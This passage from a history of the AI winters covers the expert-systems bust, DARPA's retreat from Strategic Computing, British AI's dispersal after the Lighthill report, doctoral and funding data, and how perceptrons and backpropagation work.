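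Haigh, in Communications of the ACM, contrasts expert systems with relational databases, which store business records in linked tables. Both began as bold ideas that many people thought impractical, became impressive prototypes in university and industrial laboratories, and reached the market through start-ups with close university connections. But the database companies thrived, and Oracle became one of the world's most successful businesses. This comparison makes it hard to blame the expert-systems bust on a general loss of interest in new business software, since companies would pay for an unfamiliar technology if they could keep it running.

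Some of the expert-systems business survived. A 1997 review cited by the National Research Council put the North American market at roughly $250 million, with more than 12,000 stand-alone systems in use. Teknowledge and IntelliCorp went back to consulting and custom work. Carnegie Group and Inference lasted until other companies bought them in 1998 and 1999, and IntelliCorp did not sell its assets until 2019. Many corporate AI groups lost their funding and prestige, although some carried on under other names.

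### DARPA changes direction

Strategic Computing's autonomous land vehicle drove quite well, unlike in Drew McDermott's worst case of 1984, in which the program collapsed because its vehicles failed to move. In the summer of 1987 the vehicle drove itself across open country on a route it had chosen from a digital map, avoiding gullies, bushes and rocks. At its formal demonstration that November, it averaged 14 kilometres an hour on a road, four more than DARPA required, and steered around plastic dustbins.

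The next day a panel of DARPA officials and researchers reviewed the project. Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon praised the work of Martin Marietta, the vehicle's builder, but thought demonstrations had too much influence over it. He said the company spent much of its effort looking for existing techniques that would get it through the next test, instead of integrating new research. DARPA quietly dropped the remaining milestones and ended development, keeping the vehicle only as a test bed. It cancelled that too in April 1988. The development phase had cost more than $13 million. The army had shown little interest in the vehicle, and one officer objected that it was huge, slow and painted white, and so would be an easy target.

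That autumn Jack Schwartz, a computer scientist from New York University, had taken over DARPA's computing office. Schwartz believed AI was possible but did not think more money would produce the new ideas it needed. He compared the effort to trying to row to the moon, which DARPA could not do however many rowers it hired. He preferred to back technology that was already advancing quickly, which in his view meant parallel computers. Roland and Shiman report that his office's budget for AI and robotics fell from $47 million in 1987 to less than $31 million in 1989. Spending on expert systems fell from $5.2 million in 1988 to $3 million in 1990.

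Schwartz told Teknowledge and IntelliCorp to expect no more money for their shells after their current contracts ended. Neither company had managed to combine all the promised abilities in one general tool. But he increased funding for speech recognition, which was making good progress, and for Carnegie Mellon's own experimental vehicle. Craig Fields, who had recruited Schwartz and later became DARPA's director, restored much of the basic AI budget for 1991.

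In 1989 DARPA officials drafted a plan for a second phase of Strategic Computing, which treated machine intelligence as part of software rather than as a separate area, but they never released it. The programme's work on computer design moved into a government-wide initiative in high-performance computing, with goals such as weather modelling, and Strategic Computing disappeared from the budget in 1993. It had not produced general machine intelligence, but parts of it had worked. By 1987 the navy was using an expert system at Pearl Harbor that did in 90 minutes planning work that usually took the staff 15 hours.

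### Three shocks with different causes

DARPA did not start the commercial collapse, though accounts of the second AI winter often merge that collapse with DARPA's change of direction and the decline in university research. Symbolics's revenue was already falling in fiscal 1987, before Schwartz arrived and while DARPA's applied AI budget was near its peak. The industry's troubles influenced DARPA more than the reverse. Roland and Shiman trace the hostility to AI in DARPA's computing office partly to the start-ups' failure to deliver products as quickly as investors expected.

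The two shocks also hit some of the same firms. Teknowledge was developing a tool for DARPA in Lisp, but General Motors, one of its main corporate investors, wanted its expert systems in C, a more common language. DARPA's second contract did not allow Teknowledge to spend the money on converting the tool to C. Teknowledge eventually paid for the conversion itself while its sales were falling.

Of these cuts, the one in 1986 comes closest to the outside shock that a natural experiment needs, since Congress and Reagan were trying to reduce the deficit, not judging AI. But DARPA's managers could choose where most of the loss fell. They cut Strategic Computing's 1986 AI budget only slightly, from $21.5 million to $19.8 million, while the budget for new computer designs fell from nearly $40 million to less than $25 million. Schwartz made the deeper AI cuts after 1987 because he believed the field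 had stalled, so those cuts were not an outside shock.

University research declined more gradually. In *Between the Booms*, published in *Communications of the ACM*, Haigh found no evidence that AI courses disappeared or that established staff moved in large numbers to other areas of computer science. But research grants became harder to get, which left fewer opportunities for graduate students and postdoctoral researchers. Attendance at AI conferences also fell sharply after 1986.

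AI teaching even expanded during the bust, at least in recommended curricula. The model curriculum that the ACM and another professional society issued in 1991 made AI and robotics one of ten subjects for every computer science student, though with only nine hours of lectures. Universities already had textbooks, permanent posts and courses, which changed more slowly than the market. The bust mainly hurt people at the start of their careers. A department that keeps its professors but trains fewer students can look healthy for years before the shortage becomes obvious.

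Senator's figures from an annual conference that accepted only AI applications already in use also suggest a slow decline. The word "expert" appeared in the titles of six of 30 papers in 1989, eight of 21 in 1991 and one of 17 in 1995. These numbers are small and fluctuate from year to year, and authors could drop an unfashionable word without changing their methods. Still, people were reporting working expert systems several years after the companies that sold the tools had run into trouble.

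AI funding and publications kept rising in South Korea, which is the main counterexample to the idea of a worldwide winter. Expert systems had the same weaknesses in every country, so those weaknesses alone cannot explain why American funders pulled back. Conditions specific to the United States, such as the start-up boom and DARPA's change of leadership, must have mattered too.

The comparison with South Korea is limited because Haigh, in Communications of the ACM, gives no yearly figures for the country, and its small AI community may have been growing from a low base regardless of what happened in America. Korean growth also does not show what American researchers would have achieved with steadier funding. But it does show that the decline was not universal, and Haigh suspects that English-language histories have missed other exceptions by treating AI as almost entirely British and American.

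## Where the researchers went

The sociologist James Fleck followed the careers of about 150 people who worked in British AI between 1964 and 1980. About 50 moved from one AI centre to another, 43 stayed where they were, and 15 left the field. What happened to the other 40 to 50 is unknown.

That group is large enough to change the result. If everyone in it stayed in AI, only 15 of the 150 people left, or 10 percent. If everyone in it left, the total is about 57, or 38 percent (taking the group as 42 people, so that the numbers add up to 150). Among the 108 people whose careers are known, 14 percent left. The share was probably higher among the rest, because people who leave a field stop publishing in it and lose touch with colleagues, which makes them harder to trace. Still, even if all of them left, more than 60 percent of the people in British AI stayed in it.

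These figures don't measure the effect of the cuts. The period starts nine years before the Lighthill report, so someone who left for a better job in 1968 counts the same as someone whose grant ran out in 1974. People also leave fields whose funding hasn't been cut, and there is no matching count for a comparison group such as British physicists. Fleck's data show that most of a small research community stayed together through a period that included a severe cut, but not how many would have left without it.

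### Out of Edinburgh

Many of the researchers who moved went from Edinburgh to Sussex, Essex, Imperial College London and the United States, while others went from Aberdeen to Canada. Essex then trained students who founded AI groups in Germany, the Netherlands and Australia.

*A Short History of the Early Years of Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh*, by Williams, Galanos and Yang, names six members of the group that Bernard Meltzer assembled there to work on automated reasoning: Robert Boyer, Alan Bundy, Patrick Hayes, Robert Kowalski, J. Strother Moore and Gordon Plotkin. Kowalski went to Imperial College, Hayes went to Essex, and Boyer and Moore returned to the United States. Plotkin moved to Edinburgh's computer science department in 1979, along with Rod Burstall, who had helped design the university's main AI programming language. All six continued to do research, but only Bundy was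 still in the AI department at the end of the 1970s.

It is hard to say how many of these moves the Lighthill report caused. Edinburgh's senior staff had been quarrelling for years, the university reorganised the subject in 1974, and able young researchers change jobs in good times too. The number of departures also depends on how AI research is defined. Plotkin and Burstall joined a group working on the theory of computation, so a strict count of AI researchers would exclude them both, although they stayed at the university.

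Williams and colleagues call the years after the report a lean time for British AI. By 1979 the Department of Artificial Intelligence had only four academic staff. That figure somewhat exaggerates Edinburgh's loss, because it leaves out Burstall, Plotkin and, apparently, Michie, who had a separate research unit. But four people could not do everything the earlier groups had done.

Robotics was especially exposed to departures because a team had to replace each specialist who left, whereas a logician could continue much the same work at another university given a suitable computer. Edinburgh's Freddy II, a robot that picked parts out of a heap and assembled them into toy models, required work on a vision system and a programming environment as well as the hardware. Williams and colleagues list nine people who worked on Freddy and its successor, including Stephen Salter, who later became famous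 for research on wave power. Some members of the Freddy team continued, and by 1978 they had produced a language for describing assembly tasks to a robot.

Dispersal weakened Edinburgh but helped the rest of the field. Edinburgh lost the concentration of people that had made it one of the few places in the world working on AI. Other universities gained staff who could teach the subject and supervise doctorates, and some of their students went on to start groups abroad. The field also became less dependent on one department and one funder. Edinburgh felt its losses at once, but the gains elsewhere were slower to appear because a new group needs several years to produce its first doctorates.

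The shrunken department also began to teach undergraduates, whereas the earlier Edinburgh groups had taken only master's and doctoral students. According to *Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh University* (Howe, 2007), the new department started its first undergraduate course in 1974–75, added an introductory one in 1978–79, and launched a joint degree with linguistics in 1982. Jim Howe, who led the department from 1977 to 1996, describes this as a way to integrate more closely with the rest of the faculty. It also introduced more young people to AI while funding for AI research was low.

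### Geoffrey Hinton, from Edinburgh to Toronto

Geoffrey Hinton, who later led the revival of neural networks, is the best-known researcher to pass through Edinburgh in these years. He took a degree in experimental psychology at Cambridge in 1970 and then a doctorate in AI at Edinburgh under Longuet-Higgins. His thesis, *Relaxation and its Role in Vision*, addressed the problem that each part of an image can be interpreted in several ways, and a program has to find the combination of interpretations that fits together best. In the method Hinton studied, the program adjusts many tentative interpretations until they agree.

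Longuet-Higgins left for Sussex in 1974, about four years before Hinton received the doctorate. Hinton later did postdoctoral work at Sussex too, according to a short biography from the University of Toronto. The Honda Foundation's *Curriculum Vitae of Dr. Geoffrey E. Hinton* gives dates for the posts that followed:

| Years | Post |
|---|---|
| 1978–80 | Postdoctoral fellow, University of California, San Diego |
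| 1980–82 | Research scientist, Medical Research Council Applied Psychology Unit, Cambridge |
| 1982–87 | Assistant, then associate professor, Carnegie Mellon University |
| 1987 onwards | Professor of computer science, University of Toronto |
| 1998–2001 | Director, Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit, University College London |

Psychology and neuroscience were important to Hinton's career. His Cambridge unit belonged to the Medical Research Council, so he, like Gregory in Bristol, could study how the mind might compute without asking the Science Research Council to fund artificial intelligence.

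Hinton's move to Toronto in 1987 had different causes. His work at Carnegie Mellon was going well. Between 1983 and 1985 he created the Boltzmann machine, a neural network that weighs up data and picks the most suitable answer instead of giving an absolute yes or no. In 1986 he published an influential paper with David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams on training networks with several layers. Haigh writes in Communications of the ACM that Hinton left partly because he opposed American computer scientists' involvement in the Strategic Defense Initiative, popularly known as "Star Wars". The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Geoffrey Hinton* adds that the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research had offered him funding, and that he did not want AI used in combat, while the Defense Department was then paying for AI research.

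The timing supports this account, since DARPA's spending on basic AI research did not begin to fall until after 1987. Hinton left the United States because the funding came from the military, and he left while it was still plentiful, so his move is not an example of the winter driving talent abroad. But when American funding for AI declined, one of the main researchers in neural networks was already in another country with a different sponsor. A quarter of a century later, AlexNet came out of Toronto, where Alex Krizhevsky was Hinton's student.

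Hinton stayed in research, shared a Nobel Prize with the physicist John Hopfield, and worked half-time for Google from 2013 to 2023. A career like that leaves a detailed record. Someone who finished an Edinburgh doctorate in the same years, failed to find a postdoctoral post and went to work for a bank would probably be among the 40 to 50 people missing from Fleck's count. Histories that follow the researchers who eventually succeeded will make it look easier to stay in research through a winter than it was.

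### New names for the same work

After 1987 the people most at risk worked for companies. Nobody seems to have studied them as Fleck studied British academics, so the evidence comes from scattered reports of layoffs, such as those at Teknowledge, and from the size of the market. In a rejoinder published with Sparck Jones and Lam's *Comments on Martin Lam's Article*, Martin Lam, who had written a retrospective on the Lighthill report, cites a July 1990 Wall Street Journal article on "big cutbacks" in the American AI industry. Five years earlier some market researchers had predicted AI sales of $4 billion a year by 1990, but by then estimates were no more than hundreds of millions. This shortfall doesn't show how many people lost their jobs, because companies may never have hired the staff that the forecast implied.

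Many of those who kept their jobs stopped calling their work AI. Haigh notes in Communications of the ACM that companies in the 1990s sold the basic idea behind expert systems as "business logic". Rules also became central to network security. A programmer who had encoded a specialist's knowledge in 1986 could be doing similar work ten years later in a department where nobody mentioned artificial intelligence.

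This is the corporate version of the renamed research projects that Drew McDermott imagined in 1984, and it makes any count based on job titles or project names unreliable. Such a count would exaggerate the departures from AI, because some people had only changed labels, and it would miss people who had never used the AI label. ARPA treated its speech programme of the 1970s as AI, but IBM did not use the term for its own speech group. Veterans of the speech teams at IBM and Carnegie Mellon later produced Dragon NaturallySpeaking, a commercial dictation program.

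Relabelling still hurt research. Someone who writes business rules for an insurance company keeps up their programming, but they don't train doctoral students or attend AI conferences. They might return if a company offered them an AI job, but they would be less able to lead a laboratory after ten years away from the literature.

New people also came into the field from engineering and physics. In 1994 Haigh, then a student, helped write a profile of the AI group at Manchester University. Two of its seven members worked on neural networks, and Manchester's specialists in the subject had trained in electrical engineering and physics. Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who worked on the cheque-reading system at Bell Labs, also had backgrounds in engineering and computer science. Some of the people who later rebuilt the field had therefore not been waiting for mainstream AI funding to return, and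 a survey of AI departments in 1988 would have missed them.

### Counting doctoral students

Students are easier to count than company staff. The Taulbee Survey, which annually covers the American and Canadian departments that award doctorates in computing, shows no general collapse. *The 1988-89 Taulbee survey report* (Gries and Marsh, 1990) counted 625 new doctorates, 8 percent more than the year before. The 129 computer science departments had 2,550 academic staff, an increase of 123. By 1993–94 the number of new doctorates had reached 1,005, but that figure includes computer engineering and may not be directly comparable with the earlier one.

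The Taulbee Survey has no yearly figures to show whether AI doctorates fell after 1987, because it first reported the specialties of new doctorates in its 1993–94 round, according to *1993-1994 CRA Taulbee Survey* (Andrews, 1994). Even then, many departments could not give their graduates' specialties. The mix of specialties had hardly changed by the next round, so any large shift away from AI among new doctorates must have come earlier or later. Much later, Inside Higher Ed reported a Taulbee survey in which 28 percent of new doctorates in computing and related fields specialised in AI or machine learning, more than in any other specialty.

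The general figures also make it hard to isolate the effect of the AI bust. Undergraduate enrolment in computing fell sharply in the late 1980s, so a department with fewer students interested in AI might have had fewer students in every area of computing. Jobs outside universities were also becoming more common. Vegso (2002), in *Historical Trends from Taulbee Surveys*, found that from the class of 1990–91 onwards, more new PhD graduates took their first jobs outside universities than inside them, a trend that peaked with the class of 1996–97. A computer scientist who could not get a postdoctoral post in AI had other ways to earn a living, which made it less likely that they would still be available when AI funding recovered.

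### Why the damage shows late

The number of doctorates awarded is a poor early warning because it reflects how many students started years before. Suppose a department admits 20 AI students a year and each takes six years to finish. Funding falls, and the department admits only ten a year from 1988 to 1992, then 20 again from 1993, when the money returns. It still awards 20 doctorates a year through 1993, so it looks healthy during the cut. The number drops to ten a year from 1994 to 1998, after funding has recovered. The cut produces 50 fewer graduates in all, which leaves universities with fewer candidates when they look for young professors a few years later. Universities that can't fill those jobs will train fewer students in turn.

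More money in 1993 would not have produced experienced researchers in 1994, because training took six years and funders could not shorten it by much. They could recruit from other fields or from abroad, or tempt people back from companies. Britain faced a similar shortage in 1983, when the government wanted to expand AI quickly but there were few specialists to hire.

Real figures show the same delay. *1994-1995 CRA Taulbee Survey* (Andrews, 1997) reported that the number of new doctoral students in computing fell by almost 25 percent in the 1994–95 academic year, while the number of doctorates awarded was still more than 1,000 and had barely moved since 1990. A lasting drop could have reduced the number of doctorates around the end of the decade, but enrolments rose again the next year (Andrews, 1997, *1995-1996 CRA Taulbee Survey*). Increases in enrolment also take years to affect the number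 of doctorates. The Computing Research Association (CRA, 2005), which runs the survey, noted that the number of new doctoral students had grown for a decade and expected this to raise the number of doctorates over the next one.

The decline in 1994–95 probably had little to do with grants. Andrews suggested that students were reacting to the job market, although almost all of that year's new doctorates seem to have found work. Students decide whether to spend six years on a subject partly by guessing its prospects at the end. A loss of confidence can therefore reduce the number of new students even in departments that have kept their funding, an effect that counts of grants would not show.

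Earlier stages of education also matter. Howe notes that Edinburgh's AI department had roughly 60 doctoral students after its recovery, many of whom began in a master's course it launched in 1983. That course produced 40 to 50 graduates a year. A university that closes such a course during a slump has to rebuild the supply of applicants before it can rebuild the doctoral programme.

Karen Sparck Jones, a computer scientist at Cambridge, thought AI's small workforce explained much of its slow progress. Responding to Lam's retrospective, she pointed out that Cambridge had about twenty-five times as many graduate students in biology as in AI, and more than six times as many in physics. She argued that a subject needs a long time to build up its body of researchers, and found it surprising that AI had achieved as much as it had with so few.

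Lam replied that the cause could run the other way, and that molecular biology had attracted so many people because it had delivered so much. He also dismissed the idea that the winter after Lighthill had held back results. The Cambridge figures can't settle the direction of cause, because a field's success attracts students who then add to it. But they do weaken the complaint that the Lighthill report kept the AI group small. A little over a quarter of Cambridge's graduate students in computer science were working on AI, close to the 28 percent that the Taulbee survey later found among new doctorates. The AI group was small mainly because computer science itself was small, which the Lighthill report can't explain.

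### A modern test with interrupted grants

*Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (Tham, Staudt and colleagues, 2024) comes much closer to isolating the effect of losing money than Fleck's careers or the Taulbee totals, which don't separate it from everything else that was happening. The study covers the main project grant of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the chief US funder of medical research. These grants usually last four or five years before the laboratory must apply for renewal. The study used only grants that the NIH renewed. For about a fifth of them, the new money arrived more than 30 days after the old money ran out, often because Congress had passed the federal budget late or the laboratory had to revise its application.

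Tham and colleagues linked the grants to university payrolls, tax records and census data, which let them follow everyone a laboratory had paid, including technicians and students. They compared people in laboratories that had a funding gap with people in laboratories that did not, using a method called difference-in-differences. It subtracts the change in one group after the event from the change in the other over the same period, which cancels out any fixed difference between the two kinds of laboratory. Before the gap, the interrupted laboratories had published more papers a year than the others, about 12 against nine, which eases the main worry that weaker laboratories might wait longer for their money. The results also held when the researchers allowed for how often each laboratory had to resubmit its application.

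In laboratories that depended on a single grant of this kind, a funding gap made workers 3 percentage points more likely to have no job in the United States, an increase of almost 40 percent. The effect lasted at least five years, even though the grant typically resumed within about three months. About half of those pushed out of American employment seem to have left the country. Those who kept working in the United States earned 20 percent less than people whose laboratories had no gap.

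The losses were uneven. The increase was 6.1 points for graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, but Tham and colleagues found no effect on faculty employment. People in laboratories with several large grants were also unaffected, presumably because the laboratory could pay them from another grant. Funding gaps of more than 90 days did no more harm than shorter ones, so most of the damage seems to happen at the start. One laboratory head described a technician who had taken another job before the money arrived.

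These effects are small in absolute terms, since most people in the interrupted laboratories kept working. A winter is harsher because the money does not return after three months and many laboratories lose it at once. Another laboratory head said that good people "get picked up by other labs", which is harder when the other laboratories have lost their grants too. But AI researchers could program, and in the 1980s and 1990s they had better prospects outside universities than many biologists do now. That would have kept more of them in work, though not necessarily in research.

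The NIH results fit what happened in American universities after 1987, where the bust mainly hurt people early in their careers. They also suggest that the people most likely to leave British AI in the 1970s were junior staff on a single SRC grant, who are also the hardest to trace.

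## What knowledge survived and what had to be rediscovered

When researchers leave a field, some of its knowledge can leave with them. This risk seemed especially great in AI, which *Development and Establishment in Artificial Intelligence* (Fleck, 1982) described as a craft learned by apprenticeship. Doctoral students could read about a program in a paper, but they learned from colleagues how to build one and which published programs were fragile. If most of the field's knowledge was tacit in this way, breaking up a laboratory should have destroyed much of it, even if every paper survived. Some cases fit this prediction, but several of the most important ones do not.

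### Textbooks and courses

Search and knowledge representation, the core methods of symbolic AI, survived both slumps almost intact. Knowledge representation means choosing a form in which a program can store facts and reason with them.

By the time the money ran short, teachers were already making these methods available to students outside the famous laboratories. The ACM's first model curriculum, in 1968, listed one AI course among 22, Haigh writes in Communications of the ACM. It suggested that teachers survey what various programs had achieved, because the course was "essentially descriptive". Ten years later, the recommended course had definite topics, including search and knowledge representation. Haigh found seven AI textbooks published between 1971 and 1977. All eight authors had degrees from MIT or Stanford, so the books brought what those two universities taught to places that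 could not hire their graduates.

Apprenticeship still played a part in passing on knowledge. When Haigh studied AI at Manchester in the early 1990s, during the second AI winter, the assigned textbook was a new edition of a 1977 text by MIT's Patrick Winston. But the professor who led the group had been a student of Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders.

In Edinburgh the cuts may even have encouraged researchers to write down what they knew. The shrunken department had begun to teach undergraduates, and Howe recalls that with no existing courses to copy, the staff had to build each syllabus from their research. They published the material as a textbook in 1978.

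Textbooks preserved methods better than practical experience with them. Haigh notes that they consisted mostly of detailed descriptions of specialised programs, few of which had been applied beyond carefully chosen problems. Students read SHRDLU's dialogue about toy blocks for decades, but the transcript did not show how often the program failed.

Some AI ideas also had close equivalents outside the field. From 1974 Minsky promoted "frames", which store facts and default assumptions about types of object in a hierarchy. A frame for birds might record that they fly, and the frame for robins would inherit this. Object-oriented programming, which developed at about the same time, organises ordinary software in a very similar way. Haigh first learned about inheritance in AI classes rather than programming ones, but the idea would have survived in programming even if the AI classes had closed.

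### Prolog, POP-2 and business rules

Edinburgh's most influential product of the lean years was a version of Prolog, a programming language based on logic. A Prolog programmer writes facts, such as that Ann is Bob's parent, and rules, such as that X is a grandparent of Z if X is a parent of Y and Y is a parent of Z. When someone asks a question, Prolog searches for a chain of facts and rules that proves an answer. Its method is a restricted form of one that Robert Kowalski and Donald Kuehner published at Edinburgh in 1971. Alain Colmerauer's group in Marseille wrote the first version of the language soon afterwards.

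Work on logic programming continued at Edinburgh after Kowalski left for Imperial College. David Warren and colleagues used Prolog itself to write a compiler, which translated Prolog programs into instructions that the DECsystem-10 could run directly. The DECsystem-10 was a version of the American computer that Edinburgh had wanted before the Lighthill report. Williams and colleagues credit this robust compiler with opening the way to widespread use of Prolog. Many AI laboratories had the same kind of computer, so they could run a copy instead of building their own version from a paper. Edinburgh researchers also used Prolog to write MECHO, which solved school mechanics problems stated in English and was the largest Prolog program of its time. Howe adds that Edinburgh Prolog strongly influenced Japan's Fifth Generation project.

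Michie and Howe founded Conversational Software Ltd in 1969 to develop and market POP-2, Edinburgh's older AI language. Development cost more than the market could support, and the company stopped trading, but people in British universities and industry went on using its POP-2 systems for a decade or more.

The method behind expert systems survived better than the rules written for them. Programmers and commercial products kept using rule-based automation into the 1990s, under the new name "business logic". The rules were the most expensive part of an expert system, and they were hard to reuse. For example, XCON's rules for configuring VAX computers were of little use to companies that did not sell them.

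The most ambitious attempt to write rules that would not go out of date was Cyc, which Doug Lenat began in the early 1980s. Lenat wanted to record enough everyday knowledge for a program to learn the rest by reading, and estimated that this would take about 2,000 person-years. When the industrial consortium that funded Cyc began to break up in 1994, a private company took it over, and it has since grown to 30 million rules. Everyday facts age more slowly than a parts list, but Cyc still needed an organisation to keep paying people to maintain it.

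### Systems tied to one machine

Edinburgh's assembly robot, Freddy II, was harder to preserve because its builders had made so much of it themselves. *The Versatile Assembly Program*, an account by team member Robin Popplestone, explains how it assembled a toy car and a toy boat in the early 1970s. A wide-angle camera located the parts, and a second camera pointed straight down at each cluster. If the program recognised a part, the robot moved it to a reserved area of the table. Otherwise the program treated the cluster as a heap and searched for a projecting piece to grasp. If that failed, the robot grabbed at the whole heap, and as a last resort it pushed its hand through the heap. Once it had found all the parts, the robot put them together, using a force sensor to guide pegs into holes.

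The job took the Freddy robot about 16 hours, which the University of Edinburgh's *Edinburgh Freddy Robot (Mid 1960s to 1981)* attributes to the limited computing power available to control its movements. The main computer initially had less than 200 kilobytes of memory.

Work on the Freddy robot continued after the Lighthill report. In *Robot memories*, Pat Ambler (2009) recalls that the team later ran Freddy from a DEC-10 and that Edinburgh retired the robot only in 1980, when a commercial robot arm replaced it. Freddy is now in the National Museum of Scotland.

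Later researchers made most use of what the team had learned from Freddy's shortcomings. The team had programmed the assembly of the car and boat as a list of hand positions, which was tedious and did not help with any other object. Popplestone, Ambler and Ilona Bellos developed RAPT, a language in which the programmer could specify that a hole should line up with a peg, and the computer would calculate the positions. By 1980 colleagues had connected RAPT to geometric models of the parts, and others later added vision. In the mid-1980s the group tried to make RAPT allow for small errors in the size and position of objects, but failed because of a combinatorial explosion, the problem Lighthill had emphasised.

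National Museums Scotland credits Freddy with leading directly to more advanced robot programming languages. That is true of research, but commercial assembly robots still worked from lists of positions, according to a description on the university's page, so factories could evidently manage without the more advanced languages.

Less formal records did not survive as well. Writing almost thirty years after Freddy's retirement, Ambler was unsure of some dates and could not find a copy of a 1980 film showing the robot working under RAPT. Published papers explain the main methods, but running the original programs would also require the arm, the cameras and the electronics that connected them to the computer.

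A program that doesn't need special hardware is easier to bring back. Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA at MIT in the mid-1960s. It held typed conversations by matching patterns in the user's sentences and turning them into replies. Weizenbaum published the method in 1966, and other programmers wrote many imitations, but the original code was missing until researchers found a printout among his papers. The program was only a few hundred lines long, and the printout was nearly complete but lacked some supporting functions. Rupert Lane, Jeff Shrager and colleagues filled the gaps and got ELIZA running again in December 2024. They also needed MIT's operating system from the 1960s and an emulator of the IBM computer it ran on. Other enthusiasts had already restored or built both.

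Lisp machines fall between these cases. Symbolics had written its operating system, editor and debugger in Lisp, so a programmer could stop a faulty program, inspect it, change one function and let it continue. This environment depended on special processors and the company's proprietary code, and most programmers lost access to it when the machines stopped selling. The language survived in Common Lisp, a shared version that users of several incompatible Lisps had agreed on in the early 1980s so that programs could move between machines. Common Lisp became an American national standard in 1994 and still runs on ordinary computers.

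### What a single-layer perceptron cannot compute

Neural network research is the clearest case of AI research that stopped and restarted. Most accounts date the stop to *Perceptrons*, a 1969 book in which Minsky and Seymour Papert analysed the limits of Rosenblatt's perceptrons.

A single-layer perceptron multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. It outputs 1 if the total is above a threshold, θ, and 0 if it is not. With two inputs, x₁ and x₂, it outputs 1 when

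w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > θ

Suppose the perceptron has to compute exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1. Each of the four possible pairs of inputs then puts a condition on the weights.

| x₁ | x₂ | Correct output | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 ≤ θ |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | w₁ > θ |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | w₂ > θ |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ |

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. Since θ is not negative, 2θ is at least as large as θ, so w₁ + w₂ must be greater than θ, but the last condition requires the opposite. No weights satisfy all four conditions, so training cannot find them.

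A network can compute exclusive-or once it has a hidden layer, which is a set of units between the inputs and the output. One hidden unit can output 1 when at least one input is 1, and another can output 1 only when both are. The output unit then subtracts the second signal from the first to get exclusive-or. But researchers in the 1960s did not know how to make a network learn the hidden units' weights from examples, so somebody had to choose them by hand.

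Minsky and Papert gave no proof that work on networks with more layers would be sterile, only an "intuitive judgement", as Olazaran (1991) points out in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, a thesis based partly on interviews with the people involved. David Block, a colleague of Rosenblatt's, complained in a 1970 review that they had mistaken "a temporary handhold" for "the final structure". Many readers still took their book as a verdict on neural networks in general.

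### How far the research stopped

According to legend, Minsky and Papert's book *Perceptrons* killed research on neural networks. Minsky encouraged this view in 1981, when he told an interviewer that the book had stopped papers on perceptrons and that no significant one had appeared for ten years. In The Daily Papert's *One AI or Many?*, Papert later retold the legend as a fairy tale about the two daughters of cybernetics (the study of control in animals and machines), one natural and one artificial.

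Olazaran found that two of the three main American groups had given up on neural networks before the book appeared. Bernard Widrow's group had trouble with its machines in the mid-1960s, and by then Widrow was applying one of its learning rules to antennas and telephone systems. The group at SRI ran out of money for its neural network machine in 1966 and moved into robotics.

Rosenblatt was still building perceptrons, including one called Tobermory that would see, hear and speak. But the Office of Naval Research, the main sponsor, gave grants of about $40,000 or $50,000, and ARPA, which could spend millions, preferred symbolic AI. Marshall Yovits, who had managed Rosenblatt's navy funding, doubted that a bigger grant would have achieved much, because the technology for a large machine did not yet exist. Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in 1971. Technical difficulties, lack of money and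 Rosenblatt's death all contributed to the halt, so it is impossible to say how much of it the book caused.

Some neural network research continued in the 1970s. Olazaran names twelve people who worked on neural networks or related subjects in that decade, five in Europe, five in the United States and two in Japan, and says the list is incomplete. Most had moved closer to psychology or neuroscience. Several studied associative memory, in which a network learns pairs of patterns and produces one when given the other. David Willshaw, Peter Buneman and Longuet-Higgins had published an early example from Edinburgh in 1969. In Britain, the Lighthill report threatened such work less than it threatened robotics.

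This evidence refutes Minsky's claim about ten empty years. It is weaker evidence against the narrower claim that hardly anyone was trying to train networks with hidden layers for use in AI. The remaining researchers were also isolated from one another. In 1979 Hinton and the psychologist James Anderson organised a small meeting in La Jolla, California, because they thought people were doing similar work without knowing it. Anderson told Olazaran that they had been right.

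One weakness of the interviews is that Olazaran conducted many of them in 1989, when neural networks were fashionable again. By then Minsky and Papert had a reason to play down the harm they had done, and researchers who had struggled through the 1970s had a reason to stress it. The evidence on the early departures of Widrow's group and the SRI group is more reliable, because both groups left before Minsky and Papert published *Perceptrons*, so the book could not be blamed.

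Computer science students learned little about neural networks, which the main AI textbooks of the 1980s left out or dismissed. In 1994, the head of Manchester's AI group told Haigh that neural networks were the most recent of the field's few successes. Haigh writes in Communications of the ACM that rereading this thirty years later was startling, since neural networks were as old as AI itself.

### How backpropagation trains hidden layers

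Backpropagation revived neural networks in AI. Each training example has a known correct output, so the program can easily measure an output unit's error by comparing its output with the correct one. A hidden unit has no correct output of its own, so backpropagation estimates its error from the errors of the units that receive its output.

This requires units that respond smoothly. A perceptron's output jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold, so a tiny change in a weight usually has no effect, and the program cannot tell whether to raise the weight or lower it. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams replaced the jump with a gradual curve called a sigmoid. If z is the weighted total of a unit's inputs, its output is

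f(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The slope of this curve is f(1 − f), which is greatest when the output f is 0.5 and close to zero when the unit is almost fully on or off.

For an output unit with output o and correct output t, the error signal is

δₒ = (t − o) × o(1 − o)

For a hidden unit with output h, connected to that output unit by a weight w, it is

δₕ = h(1 − h) × w × δₒ

If the hidden unit feeds several output units, the program adds up w × δₒ for all of them before multiplying by h(1 − h). It then changes each weight in proportion to the signal the connection carries times the error signal of the receiving unit.

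Suppose the correct output is 1, the network gives 0.6, the hidden unit's output is 0.5, and w, the weight between the hidden unit and the output unit, is 3. The output unit's error signal is 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.096, and the hidden unit's is 0.5 × 0.5 × 3 × 0.096 = 0.072. If the constant of proportionality is 1, w rises by 0.096 × 0.5 = 0.048. A weight that carries an input of 1 into the hidden unit rises by 0.072. Both changes move the output closer to 1. The program repeats this for all the examples, often thousands of times.

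In one backward pass, backpropagation computes how every weight affects the error. Changing each weight slightly and rerunning the network would take 10,000 extra runs at every step for a network with 10,000 weights. But backpropagation improves the network by small steps, so it can get stuck where no small step helps, even when a much better set of weights exists elsewhere. People already knew about this drawback in the 1960s.

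### One method, several discoveries

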